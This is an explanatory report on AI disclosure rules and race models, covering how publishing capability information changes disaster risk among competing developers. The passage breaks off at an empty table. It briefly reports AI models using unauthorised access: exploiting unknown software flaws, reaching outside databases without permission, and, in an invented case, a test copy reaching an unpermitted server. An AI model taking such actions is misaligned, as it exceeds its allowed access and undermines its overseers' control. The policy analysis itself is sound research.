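# AI Disclosure Rules and Racing: What Race Models Imply for Capability and Safety Reporting

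## Disclosure rules and race models: the background

An AI disclosure rule is a law, agreement or voluntary commitment that specifies what the developer of an advanced AI system must report, to whom, when, and how the report is checked. California passed one in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act ("frontier" here means the most capable systems of the day), and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. A race model is a formal game in which several actors compete to be first with a technology and can gain speed by giving up safety. Disclosure rules change what competitors know about each other, which in a race affects how much risk each competitor takes.

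Supporters of disclosure usually defend it as a safety measure. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the California law, Ziosi (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure eases the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Some of the dangers have already materialized, as models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

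Game theory gives a reason to doubt that disclosure makes AI races safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. They found, to their surprise, that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, the greater the danger of a disaster. How far this result applies to real reporting rules depends on the model's assumptions.

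### How a race model works

The players in the game are teams, each with a capability, a number that represents how good it is at building AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Armstrong and colleagues subtract the safety level from the capability to get a score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms every team.

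How much a team can gain by reducing safety depends on how widely capabilities vary. Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between zero and some ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by giving up about a tenth of the safety scale. If the ceiling is 10, the more capable team wins most two-team races whatever the other does, because no team can give up more than 1 unit of safety.

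The last part of the model is how much each team values each outcome. Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 minus the level of enmity between teams, which ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1 if teams would rather see a catastrophe than a rival's success, but they leave such cases out.

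In an example with invented numbers, team A has a capability of 0.5, team B has 0.6, and both start with a safety level of 0.7. Their scores are −0.2 and −0.1, so B wins. A could overtake B by lowering its safety to 0.59, which gives it a score of −0.09. If enmity is 0, A has no reason to do so, because B's win is worth 0.7 to A on average and A's own riskier win would be worth only 0.59. If enmity is 0.5, B's success is worth half as much to A, so letting B win is worth only 0.35 and A prefers to race. B is then behind, and it does better by lowering its own safety to 0.68 and retaking the lead than by losing to A.

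Each of those steps was sensible for the team that took it. Yet B is now winning again, and both teams expect less than they did at the start (0.68 instead of 0.70 for B, and 0.34 instead of 0.35 for A). The teams keep cutting precautions until they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists treat such points as predictions of what rational players will end up doing. Both teams might prefer to return to the start, but neither can do so alone, because the team that restores its precautions first loses the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could slide into an equilibrium in much this way, each lowering its safety a little in response to the other.

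### Who knows whose capability

In the example both teams knew both capabilities. Race modellers vary this, and they call the variants information conditions: who knows whose capability.

Teams in a race model are like two card players betting on who holds the stronger hand. A team's hand is its capability, and its bet is the risk it takes by giving up safety. With no information, neither player can see any cards, so each must make the same bet whatever their hand. With private information, as in ordinary poker, each player sees only their own cards and can fit the bet to the hand. With public information, all the cards are face up, and each player can bet based on the difference between the two hands.

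The face-down condition looks odd for companies or governments, which surely know something about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that it was close to the real state of AI research. In their view, organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there, so they couldn't tell how well placed they were. That defence is weaker now because leading developers track their own progress with detailed internal measurements, which makes private information the more natural description of where they start.

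Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who built on the 2013 model, describe two opposite intuitions about making private information public. An actor that doesn't know where its rivals stand may wrongly believe it is behind and start a dangerous race to catch up. But an actor that does know may learn that its rivals are close and cut corners for a small edge. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the top AI laboratories regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest significantly in safety research, which fits the 2013 prediction poorly. They attribute the mismatch to assumptions in the earlier model, such as the assumption that the more capable actor is certain to win when precautions are equal. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

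Armstrong and colleagues call their finding an example of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011) defined the term in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set out only to catalogue such harms, without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so the label does not by itself settle whether anyone should keep a fact secret. The race game differs from the ordinary competitive case that Bostrom describes, in which a rival learns something, grows stronger and leaves you worse off. Revealing the teams' capabilities in the race game changes only how much risk they are willing to take, not the capabilities themselves, and the team that learned the fact can suffer from the disaster along with everyone else.

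Armstrong and colleagues doubted that outsiders could do much about what teams know. They thought outsiders might encourage teams to share more knowledge in some situations and keep it secret in others, but added that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need for any agreement. Governments that write disclosure rules can now influence what teams know in several ways.

### The four parts of a disclosure rule

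Larkfield, an invented developer, finishes training a model in May and files a report with a national regulator fifteen days later. The report gives the amount of computation used in training and the model's result on a test of breaking into computer systems, where it completed 62 percent of the tasks, against 35 percent for Larkfield's previous model. It also describes how staff monitor the model, and records that in April a test copy reached an outside server it had no permission to use and that staff shut the copy down within forty minutes. An independent evaluator repeats the break-in test and gets 60 percent, but nobody outside the company examines the monitoring. In July the regulator publishes a single line stating that a Larkfield model has crossed the government's threshold for cyber capability.

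The rule behind this report has four parts: content, audience, timing and granularity, and checking.

Content is what the developer must report. Larkfield's report contains four kinds: capability (the test results), safety practice (the monitoring), incidents (the April episode) and compute (the computation used in training). The 2013 finding concerns capability alone. The game's three information conditions differ in who knows whose capability, and none covers a team that shows its rivals what precautions it takes. A rule that made developers report only safety practice would therefore fall outside that finding in principle, but in practice a report of one kind can reveal information of another. A rival who hears that Larkfield's test copy got into an outside server learns something about what Larkfield's model can do, and the amount of computation suggests how large the model is. Ziosi's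 examples of incidents, in which models exploit unknown software flaws, reveal as much about capability as about harm.

A report's audience is whoever gets to see it. The full Larkfield report goes only to the regulator and, for the break-in test, to the evaluator. This is restricted disclosure, in which only a government, a regulator or an independent evaluator may see the material. Larkfield's competitors see only the July line. The regulator is not a player in the race game, so the game remains one of private information until something reaches the other teams through publication or a leak. A rule that sent the same pages to the public in May would reveal Larkfield's private information to the other teams.

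Timing and granularity make up the third part. Timing covers when the report is due and how old the information is when it arrives. By July, Larkfield may have a better model than the one its competitors are reading about. Granularity is how detailed the report is, which can range from a single line, "threshold crossed", to full test results. With the two scores, 35 and 62 percent, a competitor could compare its own result on the same test and judge both the gap and how fast Larkfield is moving, neither of which it could judge from the single line. Even that line is informative, because showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try for it and succeed, as Bostrom observes.

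Larkfield's report has to be checked before anyone can know whether it is true. The evaluator's result of 60 percent supports Larkfield's figure of 62 percent. But nobody outside the company has checked its account of the monitoring, so a reader who distrusts Larkfield cannot tell whether the programme is thorough or only well described. Checking also matters for the race, because a rival that doubts a published figure will act on its own guess. The California approach, summed up in the title of Ziosi's study, combines disclosure with verification. Companies choose and disclose their practices, and public bodies get the power to verify their claims.

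Disclosure rules can vary separately in how much detail they require, who sees it, and how closely disclosures are checked. A rule may require very detailed capability results for a tiny audience or coarse results for everyone. It may require close checks of incident reports but none of safety claims. So the question of whether "transparency" makes a race safer or more dangerous is too broad to have one answer.

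### A close race in late 2026

Race models matter most when competitors are close and the stakes are high, and the leading AI developers were very close in the second half of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI. Both models had successors by November. Around the middle of that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI level at 174 by the end of the month.

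The heads of the same companies were calling for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed internal figures on how well the company's models predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures use log-perplexity, which measures how far off a model is when it predicts the next fragment of text; lower is better. Pachocki proposed "common limits" on this and other measures (quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*), which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

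AI companies normally treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Outsiders, including rival laboratories, could now analyse the figures themselves, and within two days Cotra and Denain (2026) had done so in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. They fitted a line to the figures and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

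The disclosure was public and detailed, with a figure for each of 13 models, but it was weaker in what it covered and how easily others could check it. The figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out what later training adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, so a competitor who took the number for overall capability would have missed most of OpenAI's progress. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, which makes the measurement hard for an outsider to repeat. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes the test set is small.

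The figures also do not show how OpenAI compares with its competitors, which bears directly on the 2013 puzzle. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so OpenAI's curve cannot yet be compared with anyone else's. A competitor can see how fast OpenAI is moving but not which of them is ahead. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and the rest to publish their own scores, even if nobody can compare them across companies at first. A common limit, however, works only if a given value means the same thing at every laboratory, and Pachocki hopes that developers will find transferable ways to compare their models. If they did, and everyone's scores were public, each developer could see its rank and the size of the gap, at least on this one measure.

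## How knowing a rival's capability changes disaster risk

If developers did publish comparable scores, the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the exact safety level the leader would keep. It also gives safety levels for teams that know less. In the model, n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the second-place team. Each team's capability is random, with every value up to a maximum of μ equally likely.

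### What each team does with what it knows

With public information, the leader has to consider only the laggard directly behind it. Suppose the leader's safety level is s and the laggard's capability is lower by Δ. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader gains nothing from taking more risk than it needs to win, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

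In the earlier example, team A has a capability of 0.5, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The capability gap is 0.1, so B ends the race at a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, down from the 0.7 at which both teams started. B still wins, but its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Private information is easiest to analyze with two teams. In equilibrium the more capable team always wins, so a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it loses ε in every race it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of εx/μ. In return it overtakes rivals slightly stronger than itself, and each of those wins is worth es more than a defeat. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives es = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. This rate appears because stronger rivals are also more careful, so their scores lie closer together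 and a small cut in safety overtakes more of them. The solution is s = x/(1 + e). Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams have more to protect. B, with a capability of 0.6, would keep a safety level of 0.4.

Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, a gain worth εes/μ. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If the capability ceiling μ is 1, A and B both choose complete safety. Their disaster risk is therefore zero when they know neither capability, 60 percent when each knows only its own, and 80 percent when each knows both.

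Armstrong and colleagues compare the conditions by averaging the winner's risk over every possible draw of capabilities. In the formulas below, any safety level above 1 counts as 1.

| Information condition | Winner's safety level | Average disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
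| Public | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

### Private and public information change places

Four combinations of ceiling and enmity are enough to show the pattern for two teams. A higher ceiling makes skill matter more in the race and risk-taking matter less.

| Ceiling μ | Enmity e | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
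|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but today's developers already have private information, so a disclosure rule moves a race from the private column to the public one. That raises the risk in the second and fourth rows, lowers it in the third and leaves it unchanged in the first. Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of their paper that public information can be safer than private information, and they would encourage sharing only when capability counts for little and enmity is low. In the abstract, they state only that more knowledge means more danger. In the 2016 journal version, they qualify the policy lesson with the phrase "should these results persist in more realistic models".

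The reversal occurs because private and public information create danger in different races. With private information, only weak teams gamble, so a disaster requires a weak team to win, which happens only when both teams are weak. With public information, the danger comes from close races, whether the teams are strong or weak. As the capability ceiling μ rises, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do. When μ is at least e + 1, the two-team disaster risk is (e + 1)²/(3μ²) with private information and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) with public information. Doubling a high ceiling therefore cuts private risk to a quarter but public risk only to about half.

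For each level of enmity below 1, there is a capability ceiling at which disaster risk is the same with public and private information. Public information is safer below that ceiling, and private information is safer above it. The ceiling is about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5 and about 2.47 at an enmity of 0.2, so public information is safer over a wider range when rivals mind losing less. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer than private information.

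These figures average over all possible races, but a regulator has to deal with a particular one, and the safety rules apply there too. If the leader's capability is x and the laggard's is y, the leader keeps a safety level of x/(1 + e) when capabilities are private and (x − y)/e when they are public. Publication therefore makes the race safer if y is below x/(1 + e) and more dangerous if it is above. At an enmity of 0.5, publication makes the race safer if the laggard has less than two thirds of the leader's capability. If the ceiling is no higher than 1 + e, the chance that publication makes a race safer is 1/(1 + e), or two in three at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 1 the chance is one in two, and in the first row of the table the races that publication improves exactly offset the ones it makes worse.

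With an enmity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 4, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises public risk from 0.12 to 0.27, because some team is more likely to be close behind the leader. Private risk falls slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. At a ceiling of 1, private risk instead rises from 0.56 to 0.72.

### When a small lead only improves the odds

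Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the 2013 model's two teams and its score, capability minus safety, but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. Instead, a team that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), a logistic contest function in which m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, each team has an even chance of winning, whatever the scores. A lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time at m = 6 and more than 99 percent of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the game approaches the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with new technologies, where researchers have to search widely for an approach that works, and high decisiveness with improved versions of an existing one.

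At low decisiveness, both teams take full precautions whatever they know, because they would gain too little from giving up safety to justify the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that under no information and private information, disaster risk rises with decisiveness until it reaches the 2013 level. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher at very high decisiveness than at very low decisiveness. In their simulations, it rises steeply and then falls slightly beyond m = 20. No information is at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

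Publishing capabilities reduces the pressure to cut safety when rivals learn that they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing. It still leads close rivals to cut safety, and how much they cut depends on decisiveness, m. When two teams have equal, publicly known capabilities, a team that lowers its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and each extra win is worth es, where e is enmity and s is the safety level. It also loses ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.9, teams choose complete safety up to about m = 2.2, a safety level of 0.37 at m = 6, and 0.11 at m = 20.

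The safety of close rivals therefore recovers quickly as decisiveness falls. Under private information it recovers more slowly, because most of the danger comes from weak teams gambling, and their incentives change little at first. So public information becomes safer than private information once decisiveness is low enough. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with a ceiling of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens when decisiveness, m, falls below 6.

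A decisiveness of 6 is high, since of two equally capable teams, one with no precautions would beat one with full precautions more than 99 times in 100. The threshold of 6 also applies only to this example, whose ceiling and enmity are almost exactly where the two risks are equal in the 2013 model. There, disaster risk tends to about 0.495 under both conditions as m grows, so the extra danger of publication appears above 6 and then fades. With a ceiling of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is the third row of the table, where publication is safer even when the smallest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise their result for a general audience as "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive", but the hazard also requires the ceiling and enmity to be in the right range.

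Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a condition for public information to be riskier at unlimited decisiveness, and it seems to contain an error. The condition is that the ceiling μ must exceed ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). Setting the two simplified risk formulas equal gives ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e) for ceilings of at least e + 1, with a square instead of a cube. The second row of the table also conflicts with the printed condition, which puts the changeover at a ceiling of 3 when enmity is 1. At a ceiling of 2, the risk is already 0.42 with public information, against 0.33 without it. The same cube appears in their August 2023 working paper, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce it. The apparent error makes publication look safe in some races where it is not, but it concerns only the limiting case and doesn't affect the simulated example.

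Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's safety level now counts for between half and all of overall safety, and the loser's counts for the rest. A team's precautions still slow it just as much, but it gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. At m = 5, with the ceiling and enmity of their example, their formula for teams with no information gives a disaster risk of about 1 percent when only the winner counts and about 46 percent when both count equally. In their simulations, risk under public information also rises as the loser's share grows. Several AI developers now deploy powerful models at the same time, and any of them can have an accident, so their situation is closer to the equal-shares case than to the original game. If losers can cause disasters, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise policymakers to shift their attention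 from the weakest actors to the strongest, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

### Which assumptions matter

Much of the danger in the 2013 model comes from its abrupt finish line. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* explains why with a two-player race in which whoever spends more on capability wins. A player just behind its rival can always go from losing to winning by giving up a little safety, and the win outweighs the small added risk. Without that jump, a cut in safety is worthwhile only if the proportional loss in the player's chance of a good outcome, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value it would lose if its rival won. With an enmity of 0.5 and an equally careful rival, the proportional gain in the chance of winning has to be more than twice the proportional loss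 in the chance of a good outcome.

A reader's comment below the post applies this to information. Uncertainty about a rival's position blurs the cliff and full information sharpens it again, so a model with a cliff will make knowledge look dangerous. The commenter thinks real races mostly have no cliff, since nobody can be sure who will win and the runner-up can still capture a lot of value, and so doubts that a little more information does harm. The simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues only partly support this doubt. Their model has no cliff at any finite level of decisiveness, but publication still does harm above m = 6, so the harm depends on how steep the slope is.

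The post also describes a case without enmity, in which one player doesn't care who wins but faces a rival that is likely to win and careless about safety. After a reader corrected the arithmetic, the answer was that this player should start moving resources from safety to capability if its own chance of winning is below one in four, to keep the dangerous rival from winning. A team's behaviour can therefore depend as much on what it believes about its rival's precautions as on what it knows about its rival's strength, but the three information conditions don't cover precautions.

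The 2013 model also assumes that all teams have the same enmity and the same prospects. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets players differ in how much they want to win. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make a stronger product. If the loosest player goes past some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete with their products. All players end up with equally loose restrictions, because anyone stricter than the loosest player can loosen to match it and gain strength without adding risk. That shared level depends only on the player most willing to gamble. If strength is decisive enough, every player drops all restrictions, even if they all value victory very little compared with survival.

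The number of competitors is a poor guide to whether a race needs more openness or less, because models differ on how it affects risk. Polborn finds that risk is highest with two competitors, because with more of them a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins. By his equilibrium condition, this holds as long as the most reckless player values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. In the 2013 model with public information, extra teams always add danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) also finds that fragmentation is harmful. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. The remedies it considers include mergers, resource regulation and cautious public entry, none of which is a disclosure rule.

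Players in Polborn's model know each other's strength, so it can't compare private with public information about capability. It does have implications for safety reporting. Total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being careful when another is reckless, though safer equilibria may also exist. If the players choose in turn, only the safest equilibrium survives. This requires each player to see what earlier players chose, which a verifiable safety report would show. The most reckless player sets the level of risk for everyone, so a reporting rule that leaves that player out misses the most important choice.

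How a wide capability gap affects disaster risk may depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is only moderate or if the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In the 2013 game, a larger gap never raises risk, because a laggard far enough behind has nothing to gain by trying.

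All the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once, at the same time, so none can see a competitor break a promise and respond. The model therefore leaves out much of what reporting is for. OpenAI's proposed common limits, for example, depend on each developer holding back as long as it can see the others doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in a longer game with agreements, information can sometimes leave everyone better off, because states can make their conduct depend on what others do. In models with repeated moves, progress can also stay hidden while a rival decides whether to slow down, a problem that cannot arise in a one-shot game.

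Their model also treats decisiveness as a number that everyone knows. In reality, states act on beliefs about it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state may cut safety merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. They expect such beliefs to rise when progress looks rapid and technical parameters look certain. If so, a capability report can affect a race without revealing who is ahead. The log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November gave no ranking, but they showed steady progress becoming much faster. A competitor could infer that effort now reliably produces results, so a small lead matters more than it used to. Nobody has tested whether competitors read the figures this way.

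Finally, these models take as given what competitors know about each other's capabilities, a limitation that Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Real developers and states choose what to publish, and they also bluff and spy. A disclosure rule adds to what competitors already reveal or find out. If they already know most of what the rule would make public, publication will do little to raise or lower the risk of disaster.

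### What a rule-maker would have to measure

A rule-maker who trusted these models would need to estimate the capability gap, the enmity between rivals and the decisiveness of the race before deciding whether to publish capabilities, and all three are hard to estimate.

The gap is the easiest to misread, because the models measure it in units of safety, as the share of its precautions that the laggard would have to give up to overtake the leader. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index therefore doesn't by itself show whether the race was close in this sense. If a developer could gain ten points by dropping all its precautions, the gap would be 0.2, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader would have a safety level of 0.4 under public information. If dropping every precaution gained only four points, the same lead would be a gap of 0.5, and the leader could maintain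 complete safety at the same enmity. So a regulator would need to know how much performance developers lose by taking precautions, as well as their benchmark scores, which developers have far more practice at reporting.

Enmity is a preference that no test will reveal, but policy can change it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Firms mind losing less when the winner has to give away much of the prize. If firms pledge half the prize, and regard the donated money going to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the enmity that governs their choices falls to 62.5 percent of its original value. An enmity of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues also find that firms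 rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge once they learn each other's capabilities. A government that wanted to publish capabilities could therefore try to lower enmity first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they infer it from how confident the people involved sound. A rule-maker could also look at how often a developer that trails at one release leads at the next. In late 2026 the top position changed hands within weeks, which suggests that small leads were not very decisive. But these were leads in current products, while the race models concern being first with a technology that decides the contest. Decisiveness can rise late in a race, as it did during the development of the atomic bomb, so an estimate from this year's releases could be out of date when it matters most.

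The cost of a disaster may also belong on the list. The 2013 model holds that cost fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing and pausing. It uses the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, technological uncertainty and the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which can exceed anything the winner could gain.

Someone must see the developers' reports to estimate any of this, which favors restricted disclosure before any publication. A regulator could then publish the gap when it is wide and withhold it when it is narrow. But competitors would soon work out the policy and could infer from the regulator's silence that the race was close. Publishing on a fixed schedule whatever the gap avoids that problem, but it reveals close races, where publication is harmful.

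## Why hidden progress makes it harder to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these remarks as its starting point. Both executives were describing conditional restraint, a willingness to slow down as long as rivals do the same. A developer can act this way only if it can find out what its rivals are doing in time to respond.

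One-shot race models don't let players watch each other and adjust, as they could if they moved repeatedly. The closest these models come is the "Trust" case in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which two states would each rather both pause than both race, but each fears that the other will race to victory while it pauses. Because each state moves only once, the outcome depends on how far diplomacy has convinced each side beforehand that the other will pause.

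### A race without a finish line

In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so two units of time at full speed add 2 to it. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

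Fudenberg and Koh represent the state of alignment research and society's preparations as a safety threshold, which rises separately from the frontier at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A pause therefore doesn't remove the danger at once, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

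Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh count no other harm to the firms, but they note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the damage to society.

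### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at some distance above the safety threshold and waits for its rival to catch up or for safety to advance. Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. They pause if they are a little above it and race if they are far above it.

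Whether each profile is an equilibrium depends on how the hazard compares with the growth in profits from racing. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races while its rival's speed stays the same, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, which is more because the rival doesn't speed up too and reduce the gain.

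When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the risk even if both firms race, and there is no equilibrium in which they keep pacing. When λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm wouldn't race even if its rival kept to the pace, and only the pacing profile is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both the racing and pacing profiles are equilibria. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

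For example, one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.75, the firms lose more than they gain if both race (0.75 against 0.5), but a firm racing alone gains more than it loses (1 against 0.75). Each firm would most like to race while the other paces, but it holds back because it expects that the other would then start racing too.

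In the simplest arrangement of this kind, a grim trigger, both firms pace until either stops pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat works exactly when both firms do better by pacing forever than by racing forever. The threat is believable because, in that range, a firm does best to race if its rival is racing.

A firm can't bring this about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety threshold with a small lead. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival races regardless, the leader has only lost its lead. Slowing down and then resuming the race earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its current profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. So full observation makes restraint possible,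 but firms that expect a race will still race.

Firms also cannot always return to pacing later. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, two tied firms will pause and wait for safety only if they are within about 0.04 of the threshold. If they are farther away, racing is better for them than waiting. A firm at full speed covers a distance of 0.04 in less than a tenth of a unit of time.

Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But conditional behaviour can also be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the gains from a firm's own progress exceed its discounting and the hazard combined, firms can do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development, each holding back because it expects a turn of its own.

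### What a deployment lag changes

So far each firm has always seen its rival's current capability, but real developers have better models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag of fixed length L, so a model finished today is released, and becomes visible to others, L units of time later. Profits and the hazard also depend on what the firms have deployed. At the start, both firms know that both have been pacing.

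Suppose one firm moves to full speed. For the next L units of time, its rival sees only models from before the change, so it keeps pacing. The rival starts to race when the first of the faster firm's new models comes out, and by then it is (1 − g)L behind. The gap never closes because both firms now develop at the same speed, so the first firm keeps the extra profits from its lead until a disaster ends them.

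With a constant hazard, the payoff from breaking away is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term is what the firm earns from models it builds before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns from those it builds afterwards. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). All these payoffs are multiples of the firm's current rate of profit. With the numbers used so far, a is 2.25, b is 2.75 and pacing is worth 0.400.

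| Deployment lag L | Lasting lead | Extra profit from the lead | Payoff from breaking away | Compared with pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
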